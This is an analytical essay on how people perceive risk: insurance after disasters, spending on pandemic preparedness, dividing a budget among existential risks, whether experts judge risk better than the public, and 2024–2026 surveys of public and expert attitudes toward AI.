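People often buy insurance just after a disaster and drop it later. In *Why your clients will buy insurance only after a disaster* (Contant, 2019), Kunreuther lists six biases behind this pattern, including "amnesia", or forgetting the lessons of past disasters. In a 2014 article, the economist Justin Gallagher found that the number of flood policies in American communities rose by about 9% in the year after a flood, then gradually returned to its earlier level over roughly nine years. In California, about 22% of homeowners had earthquake insurance before the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake and about 37% had it four years later, but by the late 2010s little more than one in ten did. Forgetting explains at most part of that fall, because prices and terms also changed greatly after insurers lost heavily in the 1994 Northridge earthquake.

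Buying insurance after a flood can be sensible, because the flood may show that the area is more dangerous than people thought. Dropping the policy after a few dry years is harder to justify. Suppose a homeowner thinks the yearly chance of a flood is equally likely to be 1% or 4%, for an average of 2.5%. A flood should raise this estimate to 3.4%. Nine dry years should then lower it only to about 3.3%, because dry years are common at either rate. A homeowner whose concern has returned to its old level by then has given the dry years far too much weight or has forgotten the flood. Some of the decline may also come from new residents who never knew about the flood.

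Learning from uneventful experience would produce the same pattern, since most years bring no flood.

### Other reasons not to insure

Kunreuther's team asked homeowners whether they expected federal aid after a disaster, and was surprised to find that most expected none. Most also seemed not to have considered how they would recover. Homeowners who judge the danger correctly might still go without flood insurance if they counted on the government to cover their losses, but these answers fit neglect better than a deliberate reliance on aid.

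Price matters too, and higher coverage in richer communities suggests that some people can't afford the premium. But price alone can't explain why so few people bought heavily subsidized insurance in the 1970s. *Do Disaster Experience and Knowledge Affect Insurance Take-up Decisions* (Cai and Song, 2016) lists distrust, poor financial knowledge and lack of credit as possible reasons farmers don't buy weather insurance, but notes that demand stayed low in experiments that removed some of these obstacles.

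Optimism about oneself, by contrast, is a mistake about probability. Slovic and colleagues cite studies in which the great majority of people thought they were better drivers than average and less likely than average to be harmed by products they used. An optimistic homeowner might estimate the risk to their street accurately but put the risk to their own house much lower. Researchers need to ask about both to detect this.

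Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, offer an explanation that involves no bias for why people don't insure against rare disasters. Finding out the true probability of a rare event takes time and effort, so it may be reasonable to look into insurance only when the expected gain justifies that effort. Someone who expects to gain $20 from a good policy but would need an afternoon to work out whether it is good might sensibly ignore the question.

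Laboratory experiments can remove most of these obstacles. In McClelland's second experiment, participants did not have to consider disaster aid or research the odds, and everyone faced the same 1% chance of losing $40. Some still bid nothing, so neglect does not depend on those obstacles. But losing $40 is much less serious than losing a house, and people may not bother about a risk with an average loss of 40 cents. Many people do reasonably well when the problem is clear. *Insurance Decision-Making For Rare Events* describes a simulated hurricane-insurance market with stated and stable odds, in which 63% of participants behaved consistently with standard economic theory, although they may have been following some other rule that led to the same choices.

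### Preparing for a pandemic

Governments face a similar choice when they decide how much to spend on disasters that may not come for decades, and before 2020 pandemics were the clearest example. In 2016, a commission convened by the US National Academy of Medicine estimated that pandemics would cost the world an average of about $60 billion a year, and recommended spending an extra $4.5 billion a year on preparing for them. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation later estimated that donors gave about $374 million for pandemic preparedness in 2019, less than 1% of all international health aid. That figure is not directly comparable with the $4.5 billion, because the commission expected governments to pay for much of the work at home. But the main US federal grant for state and local health emergencies fell from about $940 million in 2002 to about $675 million in 2020, before adjusting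 for inflation.

Spending on preparedness tended to rise after alarms, much as insurance purchases rise after floods. The American grants had grown after the anthrax letters of 2001. In 2005, when bird flu was in the news, President George W. Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for a pandemic. In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an international panel, warned of a cycle of "panic and neglect".

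Britain's 2017 National Risk Register listed pandemic influenza among the gravest risks to the country and said it could kill up to 750,000 people, but it suggested that other emerging infectious diseases could cause up to about 100 deaths. Officials may therefore have prepared too little for a danger they recognised and also underestimated a less familiar version of it.

The commission's estimate, made before COVID-19, is better evidence that spending was too low than the pandemic itself is, since an unlikely event can follow a sensible decision. But the estimate depended on uncertain assumptions about rare pandemics. Low spending could also reflect political incentives, because preparedness costs money now, its benefits may arrive under another government, and other countries share them without paying.

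People may also find preparation less appealing because it reduces a danger without eliminating it. Slovic and colleagues asked students about two vaccines against a disease that would strike 20% of the population. Both vaccines would cut a person's risk from 20% to 10%. When the vaccine was described as working for half of the people who took it, 40% said they would get it. When it was described as giving complete protection against one of two equally common strains and none against the other, 57% said they would.

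### Dividing a budget among existential risks

Surviving one danger that could end humanity is little use unless we survive the others too. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, studied how this changes the best way to spend a limited budget. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving them all is the product of the chances of surviving each one. Suppose humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one risk and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 40% to 80% gives an overall chance of 3.2% (0.04 × 0.80). Raising the 4% to only 9% does better, at 3.6% (0.09 × 0.40), because it more than doubles the chance of surviving that risk.

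In the general version, s is the current chance of surviving a risk and a is how much that chance would rise if the whole budget went to it. Spending a share v of the budget changes the chance to s + av. The overall chance of survival is the product of these chances, so the next dollar should go where it brings the largest proportional gain. That gain is a/(s + av), or 1/(s/a + v), so the money should go first to the risk with the lowest ratio of s to a. If spending raises that risk's s/a + v to the next-lowest ratio, the two risks should share what remains, and so on. If the gains added up instead, the whole budget would go to the risk with the largest a, whatever its s.

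Researchers gave Americans recruited online an imaginary $100 million to divide among three risks, with all the probabilities stated. Across three versions of the task, 2,072 people passed an attention check. They correctly gave more money to risks that responded better to spending, but spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the risks humanity was least likely to survive. In a simple model of choices in the first version, current survival chances had only about a quarter of the weight that the best allocations required. Restating the problem in terms of survival did not help, nor did showing people how many times higher each survival chance would be if that risk received the whole budget.

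We can use that fitted model to estimate how much the mistake reduces humanity's chance of survival. Suppose the chances of surviving three risks are 20%, 50% and 80%, and spending the whole budget on any one of them would raise its chance by 15 percentage points. With no spending, the chance of surviving all three is 8%. The best plan spends everything on the first risk, which raises the overall chance to 14%. The model predicts that people would divide the money about 40%, 33% and 27%, which raises it to only about 12%. They would lose about two of the six percentage points the budget could have added. The loss would be different for other sets of risks, and individual participants often departed from the model.

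The mistake would matter much less if every existential risk were small. When humanity has a 99% chance of surviving one danger and a 99.9% chance of surviving another, adding a tenth of a percentage point to either is worth almost the same. The experiment used survival chances as low as 1%, which made the product rule unusually important. It also assumed that each dollar spent on a risk did as much good as the last, but later dollars usually achieve less, which is a good reason to divide money among several risks. Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers complete spending plans with the total risk under each, so they don't have to combine the probabilities themselves.

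How much people would pay to prevent extinction also depends on how bad they think it would be. The psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber studied this with 2,507 people from Britain and the United States in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). They adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most participants agreed that humanity should try to prevent extinction. But only about a quarter of the Americans who read the basic version thought that going from 80% dead to everyone dead was a worse step than going from no catastrophe to 80% dead.

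Those who disagreed were not necessarily wrong. The first step kills four times as many people as the second, so it is worse unless one gives heavy weight, as Parfit did, to the loss of all future generations. More people judged the second step worse when the researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences, or described a catastrophe that sterilised people instead of killing them. About three-quarters did so when survival would lead to a very good future. Someone could therefore estimate the probability of extinction accurately and still want to spend much less on preventing it than Parfit would.

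## Are experts free of these biases?

Most studies of risk perception have tested students, homeowners and other volunteers. People who work with a hazard every day might judge it better. The usual evidence for this is a table in Slovic's 1987 article *Perception of Risk*, which shows how the three lay groups in *Rating the Risks* and a group of experts ranked 30 activities and technologies from 1 (riskiest) to 30 (safest). Six of the rows are below.

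| | League of Women Voters | Students | Active Club | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Police work | 8 | 8 | 7 | 17 |
| Mountain climbing | 15 | 22 | 12 | 29 |
| Swimming | 19 | 30 | 17 | 10 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |

The last column comes from only 15 people across the United States, chosen because they worked on risk assessment. They included a geographer, an economist, a lawyer and a biochemist. Their risk ratings correlated at 0.92 with technical estimates of annual deaths, compared with 0.62 for the League members, 0.56 for the Active Club and 0.50 for the students. Slovic and his colleagues concluded that most experts take "risk" to mean something close to annual deaths.

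Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, doubt that these figures show that the experts knew more. The questionnaire told people to consider the risk of dying but did not ask for a number of deaths. Lay people who also considered control or consent would therefore look inaccurate, however much they knew about death tolls. The 15 experts were also unlikely to have professional knowledge of everything from mountain climbing to spray cans.

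The experts gave 26 of the 30 items higher scores than any of the lay groups did, so they weren't simply calmer than everyone else. Their scores were probably higher because everyone scored the items relative to the least risky one, and someone who thought cars killed thousands of times as many people as that item had to give cars a very high score.

In the same 1987 article, Slovic warned that experts seem prone to many of the same biases as the public, particularly when they have to go beyond the data and rely on intuition. Dread did not predict the 15 experts' ratings, but CARISMAND's *The difference in perceptions of risk between experts and non-experts*, a summary by a European project on disasters, reports that Sjöberg later found the same dimensions behind the risk perceptions of experts and the public.

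### Are experts more accurate?

In *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, Rowe and Wright (2001) examined the nine studies that had compared experts with the public. Besides the original 15, the experts included toxicologists, nuclear scientists, aquatic scientists and computer scientists. The experts usually rated risks lower than the public did, but not always. Loss-prevention managers in North Sea oil and gas production saw its dangers much as lay people did. In another study, undergraduates and professional analysts gave very similar ratings of the political risk of different countries.

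Rowe and Wright found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public, or more accurately. The early research had methodological weaknesses, and in the more recent studies the experts also differed from the public in social and demographic traits that affect how people see risk, such as sex, age and education. Researchers who compare a mostly male, highly educated profession with the general population may be measuring the effects of sex and education rather than expertise.

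Two surveys of toxicologists show why this matters. *Intuitive Toxicology*, by Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, summarises a 1992 study by Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic that compared 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology with 262 residents of Portland, Oregon. *Intuitive Toxicology II*, by Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, compared 150 Canadian toxicologists with 1,506 members of the Canadian public. About 77% of the Canadian toxicologists were men, and the women among them tended to give higher risk ratings. Among the general public in the American study, men and more educated people were somewhat less worried about chemicals.

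These differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because college-educated members of the American public were only slightly closer to the toxicologists than other people were. The toxicologists also knew some things that most of the public did not. More than 80% of those in Canada rejected the statement that a person exposed to a cancer-causing chemical will probably get cancer some day. Fewer than half of the Portland residents, and fewer than a quarter of a national American sample, recognised that it is wrong. The danger depends on the dose.

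Knowing that the dose matters doesn't mean someone can estimate how many people a hazard kills. Of the nine studies, only the one with 15 experts had checked experts' and lay people's ratings against death rates. *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgements* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2002) therefore tested life-insurance underwriters, who assess applicants' chances of dying. Underwriters and students estimated how likely people were to die of various causes, and how often each condition killed those who had it.

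The underwriters and the students both put the hazards in roughly the right order, and both tended to overestimate the probabilities. The students' direct estimates were no worse than the underwriters', even on the question of how often a condition kills those who have it, which the chief underwriter said captured the essence of his daily work. The underwriters did modestly better than the students when comparing hazards in pairs and estimating how many times more likely one was to kill than the other. But both groups underestimated these ratios, as the students and League members had in 1978.

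### When does experience help?

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to work out when an experienced person's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Klein had studied fire commanders and other professionals whose intuitions often worked. They expected to disagree, but they agreed that people develop skilled intuition only when their environment is regular enough to provide reliable clues and they have had a chance to learn those clues through practice and feedback.

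Nurses who care for newborns can meet both conditions. Some can tell that a baby is developing a life-threatening infection before the blood test comes back positive, and they have seen enough sick babies to learn the signs. Stock traders have plenty of practice, but a share's current price should already reflect any public clue to its future price. Kahneman and Klein also cite Philip Tetlock's study of long-term political forecasts, in which highly educated specialists did no better than untrained newspaper readers. They attribute this to the difficulty of the task, since large historical events are too complex to predict far ahead.

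Weather forecasting shows how well experts can judge probabilities under favorable working conditions. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on many days, it rains on about 70% of them. In 1985, Murphy and Brown found that the US National Weather Service's forecasters beat the statistical methods then available for some kinds of weather. Wright and colleagues attribute this to large amounts of data, detailed feedback and long practice at stating probabilities. The forecast also has no effect on the weather, so the outcome is a fair test of the forecast.

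Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain more successfully than hail. Kahneman and Klein give this as an example of "fractionated expertise", in which a professional is skilled at some parts of a job but not others. They think this is the rule in most professions. The underwriters may be another example. Insurance analysts appear in a 1992 list of professions with genuine expertise, but underwriters seldom find out whether their mortality estimates were right. A customer may die 20 years after the underwriter approved the policy, and employers judge trainees by how closely they agree with senior colleagues.

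Experience without attention doesn't help much either. One study found that blackjack dealers were no better than other people at judging how often certain hands occur, although they saw thousands of hands every week. The researchers suggested that the dealers had no reason to keep track.

Experts can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who often correctly predicted which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, but he infected them because he did not wash his hands between patients.

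A successful warning about a disaster can look like a false alarm. Before 2000, many computer specialists warned that older software would fail when the year changed, and companies and governments spent heavily on repairs. The lack of serious trouble on 1 January could mean that the specialists had exaggerated the danger or that the repairs had worked, so specialists on either side could have felt vindicated.

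We can't judge from an expert's confidence whether these conditions hold. Kahneman and Klein note that people often feel confident because their information fits together well, even when that information is poor. An expert who is certain that a disaster is coming, or that it cannot happen, may have learned this from experience or may only have a coherent story.

### Engineers and rare failures

Engineers get good feedback on many things, such as how much weight a steel beam can bear. They get much less feedback on failures of whole systems, which are rare and often have causes that nobody considered.

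Slovic and colleagues describe a test of seven internationally known geotechnical engineers, who study how soil and rock behave under structures. The engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each also gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, but none of the seven ranges contained it. If the engineers had been well calibrated and their errors independent, the chance of this would have been 1 in 128. But they all judged the same embankment, so one unusual feature of the clay could have misled them all. A single test also cannot show how they perform in general.

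The same group repeated its experiment on why cars fail to start, this time using professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience. The mechanics were almost as bad as students at noticing that the diagram left out major causes. This may be another case of fractionated expertise. A mechanic quickly learns whether a repair has worked, but has little reason to learn what share of the nation's starting failures come from flat batteries, and never sees the cars that a neighbour helps to start.

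Dam engineers get even less feedback. Slovic and colleagues reported in 1980 that about 1 in 300 dams failed when the reservoir first filled. An engineer who had worked on ten dams would have had about a 97% chance of never seeing such a failure. The profession as a whole had seen enough failures to calculate a rate, but engineers typically did not estimate how likely a new dam was to fail. In 1976, the Teton Dam in Idaho collapsed while its reservoir was filling for the first time. A congressional committee blamed the engineers' unwarranted confidence that they had solved the many problems that arose during construction.

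Experts have no failure rate to consult for a disaster that has never happened, though they can still know a lot about parts of the problem. A reactor engineer, for example, may have good data on how often pumps and valves fail. But the engineer also has to judge whether they have thought of every way those parts could fail together, and they have never had an outcome to check that judgment against.

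Experts can at least check whether their probabilities are consistent, for example by checking that the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to 100%. Consistent probabilities can still be inaccurate. Wright and colleagues compare such judgments to a metre rule that is really 99 cm long, which gives the same wrong measurement every time. In their research, people whose probabilities were more consistent were not better calibrated.

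The British epidemic of "mad cow disease" shows how experts can both fail with a new danger and handle it well. In the early 1990s, nobody was known to have caught the disease from beef. According to Wright and colleagues, politicians selectively used expert predictions to reassure the public, and the predictions of deaths turned out to be poor. In 1996, the government announced a probable link to a fatal human brain disease. In 2000, the epidemiologist Azra Ghani and colleagues calculated that the evidence was consistent with a final toll of 63 to 136,000. Their range was too wide to be a guide to how much to worry, but it included the British toll so far, which is 178.

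### Alarm or reassurance?

Many of the mistakes engineers make about rare failures lead them to underestimate danger. If they miss a way for a system to fail, their estimate of the risk will usually be too low. Being too sure of a small probability can have the same effect. If the true figure is equally likely to be ten times higher or ten times lower than the estimate, the average risk is about five times the estimate. A 1978 review of the Reactor Safety Study concluded that the study's margins of error were too narrow, but could not determine by how much.

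Slovic and colleagues give other examples of false reassurance, such as doctors who treated enlarged tonsils with radiation and officials who let people watch atomic bomb tests at close range. These examples don't show that experts usually err towards reassurance, because mistakes in that direction are more likely to be discovered. A disaster exposes an expert who was too calm, and an inquiry often follows, but an expert who was too worried may get a harmless product banned without anyone finding out that it was harmless. The underwriters, whose estimates the researchers could check, erred towards alarm.

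Employment may push experts in either direction. Respondents to the toxicology surveys said whether they agreed that if a chemical causes cancer in animals, "we can be reasonably sure" it will cause cancer in humans. The Canadian survey also included a question that didn't mention cancer, about whether an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's. The table shows how many toxicologists agreed.

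| Statement | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer in animals means cancer in humans (US) | 22% | 49% | 53% |
| Cancer in animals means cancer in humans (Canada) | 42% | 58% | 56% |
| Animals' reactions predict humans' (Canada) | 68% | 72% | 68% |

Toxicologists in industry generally trusted animal tests about as much as other toxicologists did in Canada, and somewhat more in the American survey, but they were more doubtful than the others when a test found cancer. If they were simply sceptical of animal tests, they should have doubted them whether or not a test had found cancer. This looks like a bias towards reassurance, since a positive cancer test can be very costly for a chemical company.

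Slovic and colleagues were more cautious about the cause. The Canadian groups had only 37 to 60 people each, so the difference there could be chance, though it was in the same direction as the larger American one. Toxicologists in industry also had more experience of product testing and of work with human subjects, and may have had good reasons to doubt that tumours in rats predict cancer in people. Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues (1997) found in *Evaluating chemical risks* that British toxicologists in industry also had more favourable attitudes to chemicals than those in universities. None of the surveys shows which group was right. Academics and regulators could be biased towards alarm, for example if a regulator expects more blame for missing a dangerous chemical than for restricting a safe one.

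Toxicologists disagreed even when they were given the same data. The Canadian survey included a summary of four studies of an unnamed chemical, each on rats or mice of one sex, and asked how strong the evidence of cancer was in each. Only eight respondents, or about 6%, agreed with the majority of an official American panel on all four. Women, and people who thought nuclear power was very risky, tended to see stronger evidence of cancer. Views on nuclear power should be irrelevant to whether the chemical caused cancer in rodents, so this suggests that general attitudes to risk influence technical judgments. The influence was limited, however, as these two characteristics and two others explained only about 16% of the differences between respondents. Even that figure may be too high, because the researchers had picked the four from many candidates, which tends to exaggerate such figures.

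Experts may also see less risk in their own field than other people do. In a 1994 study that CARISMAND describes, Sjöberg and Drottz-Sjöberg found that specialists in nuclear waste and radiation rated all the hazards of nuclear technology as low, but rated radon, a natural radioactive gas, as high as the public did. In *Radiation risk perception*, a comparison of 332 experts with 1,020 lay people, the experts also saw less risk than the public in nuclear waste and reactor accidents, but more in natural radiation and medical X-rays.

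Loyalty to the nuclear industry could explain this pattern, but so could experts' knowledge that most people receive far more radiation from natural sources and medical scans than from nuclear power. The experts' higher ratings for X-rays suggest that they don't play down the risk of every technology that uses radiation. But normal doses are a poor guide to the chance of a major accident, so experts could be right about X-rays and still underestimate the risk from reactors.

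Career choice also complicates the comparison. Sjöberg suggests that experts may have formed their view of a risk first, then entered the field partly because of it. Someone who thinks nuclear power is very dangerous is unlikely to train as a reactor engineer, so reactor engineers might be less worried than the public even if their training taught them nothing about accidents. Sjöberg adds that knowledge explains very little of the variation in perceived risk among the general public. This makes it less likely that knowledge explains the whole gap between experts and the public, although few lay people know as much as a specialist.

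Career choice can also produce alarm among experts, because people who are worried about a hazard may decide to study it or campaign against it. Both effects are plausible in AI. Experts in the field tend to be more optimistic than the public, while specialists in existential risk give higher probabilities of extinction than superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts). A survey of people working in a field can't show whether their views come from what they learned there or what they believed when they entered. To find out, researchers would need to question students before they chose a subject and again after they had worked in it for several years.

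## How do people perceive the risks of AI?

The two opposing arguments about AI alarm both depend on how people see AI. Researchers have begun to study this by asking people to rate AI much as participants in earlier studies rated reactors and bicycles. Most of these studies cover uses of AI, such as chatbots and medical diagnosis, rather than a catastrophe. Pollsters ask about human survival, but their questions are poor measures of how likely people think a catastrophe is.

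### Generative AI on the risk map

*Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues, 2025) reports an April 2025 survey of 300 Italian workers, about half of them in IT jobs. The workers scored the overall risk of seven digital hazards from 1 to 7, then rated each hazard on nine qualities similar to those in the 1978 study. The researchers averaged five of these qualities into a dread score and the other four into an unknown score.

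| Hazard | Overall risk | Dread | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of passwords and logins | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
| Online identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 |
| Malware (harmful software) | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
| Phishing (messages that trick people) | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Internet browsing | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |

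Carbone and colleagues place generative AI in the part of the risk map where dread and unknown risk are both high. Its score for unknown risk supports this, at almost a full point above the next highest. Even the workers who found the other six hazards most familiar, most of whom were in IT, gave it an average unknown-risk score of 4.07. The evidence for high dread is much weaker. Generative AI ranked fourth of the seven hazards for dread, below malware and only slightly above the middle of the scale.

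The workers also thought generative AI was less risky than everything on the list except browsing. Those who dreaded it more tended to rate it as riskier (a correlation of 0.47), but how unknown it seemed was almost uncorrelated with their ratings (−0.05). This fits the results for the original 30 hazards, where people did not rate the newer items as riskier on the whole.

The low risk rating may partly reflect the risks AI was compared with. Identity theft is harmful by definition, while generative AI is a tool that most people use for harmless things. The questionnaire defined it as technology that creates text, images or video, and gave ChatGPT and Copilot as examples. The workers were not asked to rate a system that had escaped human control, which they might have placed very differently on the map.

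### What Germans think of 71 possible futures

In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) covered a much wider range of possibilities. They wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, from "improves our health" to "destroys humanity", and showed 15 of them to each of 1,100 people chosen to represent the German population. Participants rated how likely each outcome was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be good or bad overall.

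The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to 100. The average score was 35 for risk, 13 for likelihood, −5 for usefulness and −20 for overall value. These averages depend heavily on which statements the researchers chose, so the differences between statements are more informative.

People gave higher scores for overall value to statements they thought useful (weight 0.71) and lower scores to those they thought risky (weight −0.50). Together, perceived risk and usefulness explained 96% of the variation in value between the statements. How likely people thought a development was had no significant relation to how good or bad they thought it would be.

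The question about value told people to assume that the development would come true, so they were right to leave its likelihood out, and their answers don't show probability neglect. The 96% is less impressive than it sounds because it comes from averages, which hide disagreement between people, and because "useful" and "positive" mean nearly the same thing. The average scores for usefulness and value had a correlation of 0.90.

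### How AI experts compare

The same group put the 71 statements to 119 academics who work on AI and compared their answers with those of the German public in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025). The academics expected more of the developments to happen, but saw less risk and more benefit in them. They were not a random sample, because the researchers approached about 450 people through their own networks and lists of published authors. Fewer than half of those who took part called themselves experts or recognised authorities, and the rest chose "well-informed" or "basic knowledge".

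Experts as a group mark down a risky AI development about as heavily as the public does, although experts who see a lot of risk in AI are not much more negative about it than other experts. The finding that attracts most attention comes from comparing people with one another. Perceived benefit had about twice as much influence as perceived risk on the public's overall view of AI, and about three times as much on the experts' view, which on its own might suggest that experts discount danger. An appendix to the paper compares the statements instead of the people, and there the two groups gave risk almost the same weight (−0.48 for experts and −0.50 for the public), while experts gave somewhat more weight to benefit (0.80 against 0.71).

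The scores for individual statements say more about catastrophe.

| In ten years, AI ... | Likelihood (public) | Likelihood (experts) | Risk (public) | Risk (experts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | 67.7 | 90.5 | 68.4 | 77.8 |
| determines warfare | 23.8 | 39.8 | 66.4 | 72.0 |
| destroys many jobs | 45.7 | 56.5 | 48.7 | 46.4 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18.1 | −24.2 | 57.2 | 43.9 |
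| considers humans as a threat | −11.6 | −46.7 | 39.3 | 23.3 |
| destroys humanity | −19.8 | −76.0 | 42.3 | 30.7 |

The public leaned slightly towards thinking that humans would lose control of AI within ten years, and the experts leaned the other way. Neither group expected AI to destroy humanity, but the experts were much surer that it would not. The scores are positions on an answer scale, not probabilities, and −20 is the answer just on the "will not happen" side of the middle.

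The public gave 27 statements a higher risk score than the destruction of humanity, including AI that writes the news and AI that decides whom to hire. If people judged risk only by how terrible the outcome would be, the destruction of humanity should have come first. One explanation is that people also considered likelihood and gave a lower score to an outcome they did not expect, which would count against the strongest version of probability neglect. Another is that the question was about personal risk, and people may see losing a job to AI as a more personal risk than the destruction of humanity.

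Some people may also have answered carelessly. The worst possible score for overall value was −100, but the destruction of humanity averaged −81 among experts and only −43 among the public. Careless answers pull an average towards zero, so they could make the public look less sure than it is that humanity will survive. But they probably don't explain the whole gap in likelihood. If half of the public had answered at random and the other half had agreed with the experts, the public's likelihood score would have been about −38, not −20. The experts' figures are also uncertain, because each expert rated 15 statements and so only about 25 experts rated any given one.

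### AI enters the top ten fears

Chapman University in California regularly surveys Americans about their fears, and AI reached the top ten for the first time in October 2026. *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear* (Paul, 2026) reports that 51.9% of over 1,200 respondents feared AI harming the political process and 49.7% feared it harming the economy. These fears ranked third and seventh, according to Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026).

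The new ranking is weaker evidence of growing fear than it looks. Paul writes that Chapman University had not asked about AI before, but *The Chapman Survey of American Fears Wave 11* (2025) ranked AI replacing workers 17th by the share of people who said they were "afraid" or "very afraid" of it, at 49.2%. AI harming the economy ranked seventh in 2026 with 49.7%, a share that would have placed it only 17th in 2025.

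A fear could reach the top ten with a smaller share of respondents in 2026 because people reported less fear of other things. Fear of corrupt officials fell from 69.1% to 61.1%, and fear of a loved one becoming seriously ill fell from 58.9% to 51.8%. AI replacing workers, the item closest to the one from 2025, made only the top 25. AI therefore climbed the list partly because Chapman asked new questions about it and partly because other fears declined. Neither of the AI fears in the top ten was about human extinction.

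The headlines overstated the survey's findings. *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI Than a Loved One Getting Cancer* (Tangermann, 2026) relied on a difference of 0.1 percentage points between fear of AI harming politics and fear of a loved one becoming seriously ill. The survey's margin of error was 3.79 points, and the item covered serious illness in general, not cancer specifically.

### Asking about human survival

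*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, a Quinnipiac University poll released on 30 September 2026, reports that 38% of Americans were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Another 25% had little or no concern.

"Could potentially threaten" covers even very unlikely outcomes. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 1 in 1,000 might reasonably call themselves very concerned, because the loss would be so great, and someone who put it at 1 in 5 might choose the same answer. The 73% therefore shows that most people don't dismiss the idea, but not that they think extinction is probable or that they overestimate the risk.

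*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a Politico poll that month showed most Americans accept that AI could outright destroy humanity. The same difficulty applies here, because people can believe that something could happen without being terrified of it. Most aeroplane passengers, for example, know that their plane could crash but aren't terrified.

When Quinnipiac also asked people to choose between two dangers, some 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. The German public likewise ranked criminal misuse well above loss of control. If dread of the uncontrollable dominated how people see AI, we would expect the opposite ranking. Misuse is also easier to imagine, because crime is familiar.

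Other polls from the autumn of 2026 measured broader concerns about AI. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of respondents said that AI was developing "too fast". People could give that answer because of jobs, schools or electricity bills, even if they had never thought about extinction.

YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI "very serious" in a poll of 18–21 September. Kahan would expect something like this partisan gap, because the egalitarians in his studies tend to be wary of new technology and commerce. But the gap may depend on who is in power. AP-NORC (2026) found that between 2024 and 2026, the share who trusted information from federal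 agencies at least moderately rose from 26% to 49% among Republicans and fell from 72% to 41% among Democrats. Views on whether the government has AI under control could reverse just as quickly.

### Do warnings about extinction crowd out other worries?

Some critics think extinction warnings distract people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this, with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, and then said how concerned they were about various dangers.

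Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe without reducing their concern about present harms. People worried more about present harms whichever headlines they had read.

The results are good evidence against one simple version of the distraction argument, in which each person has a fixed amount of worry to share out. They are weaker evidence about newspapers and parliaments, because a participant can tick "very concerned" for every item on a questionnaire, while newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time. Coverage of other risks did fall during the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants also saw only a few headlines, so the results don't show how a year of warnings would affect people.

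In these experiments, the dread theory's two dimensions did not predict which of AI's dangers would worry people most. An AI catastrophe has nearly all the features that are supposed to make a hazard frightening, yet most people worried more about familiar harms that are already happening, perhaps because they find those harms more probable.

### Do frequent users fear AI less?

People who are more familiar with AI seem to worry about it less, but the difference may be small. Marketplace reports that heavy AI users in the 2026 Chapman survey worried less about it, though its correspondent could not tell from the data whether familiarity had reassured them or whether optimists about technology use AI more. In the German survey, Brauner and colleagues measured how ready people felt to understand and work with AI. Those who felt readier saw less risk in it, but the correlation was −0.18, which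 accounts for only about 3% of the variation in perceived risk. Readiness correlated more strongly with perceived benefit, at 0.27.

Brauner and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues in which people who knew more about ChatGPT tended to think AI was riskier, as did people with more education and more interest in politics. This does not contradict the Chapman result, because using a chatbot often is different from knowing a lot about it. But it suggests that teaching people about AI won't necessarily reassure them.

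If using AI calmed people much, concern should fall as use spreads. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that 65% of American adults had used a large language model (the technology behind chatbots) in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. AP-NORC found that daily use of chatbots rose from 6% in 2024 to 11% in 2026. But Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as six months earlier. Using AI might still reassure each new user a little while bad news makes everyone more worried. Only a study that follows the same people from before they start using AI could separate these effects.

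### The autumn of 2026

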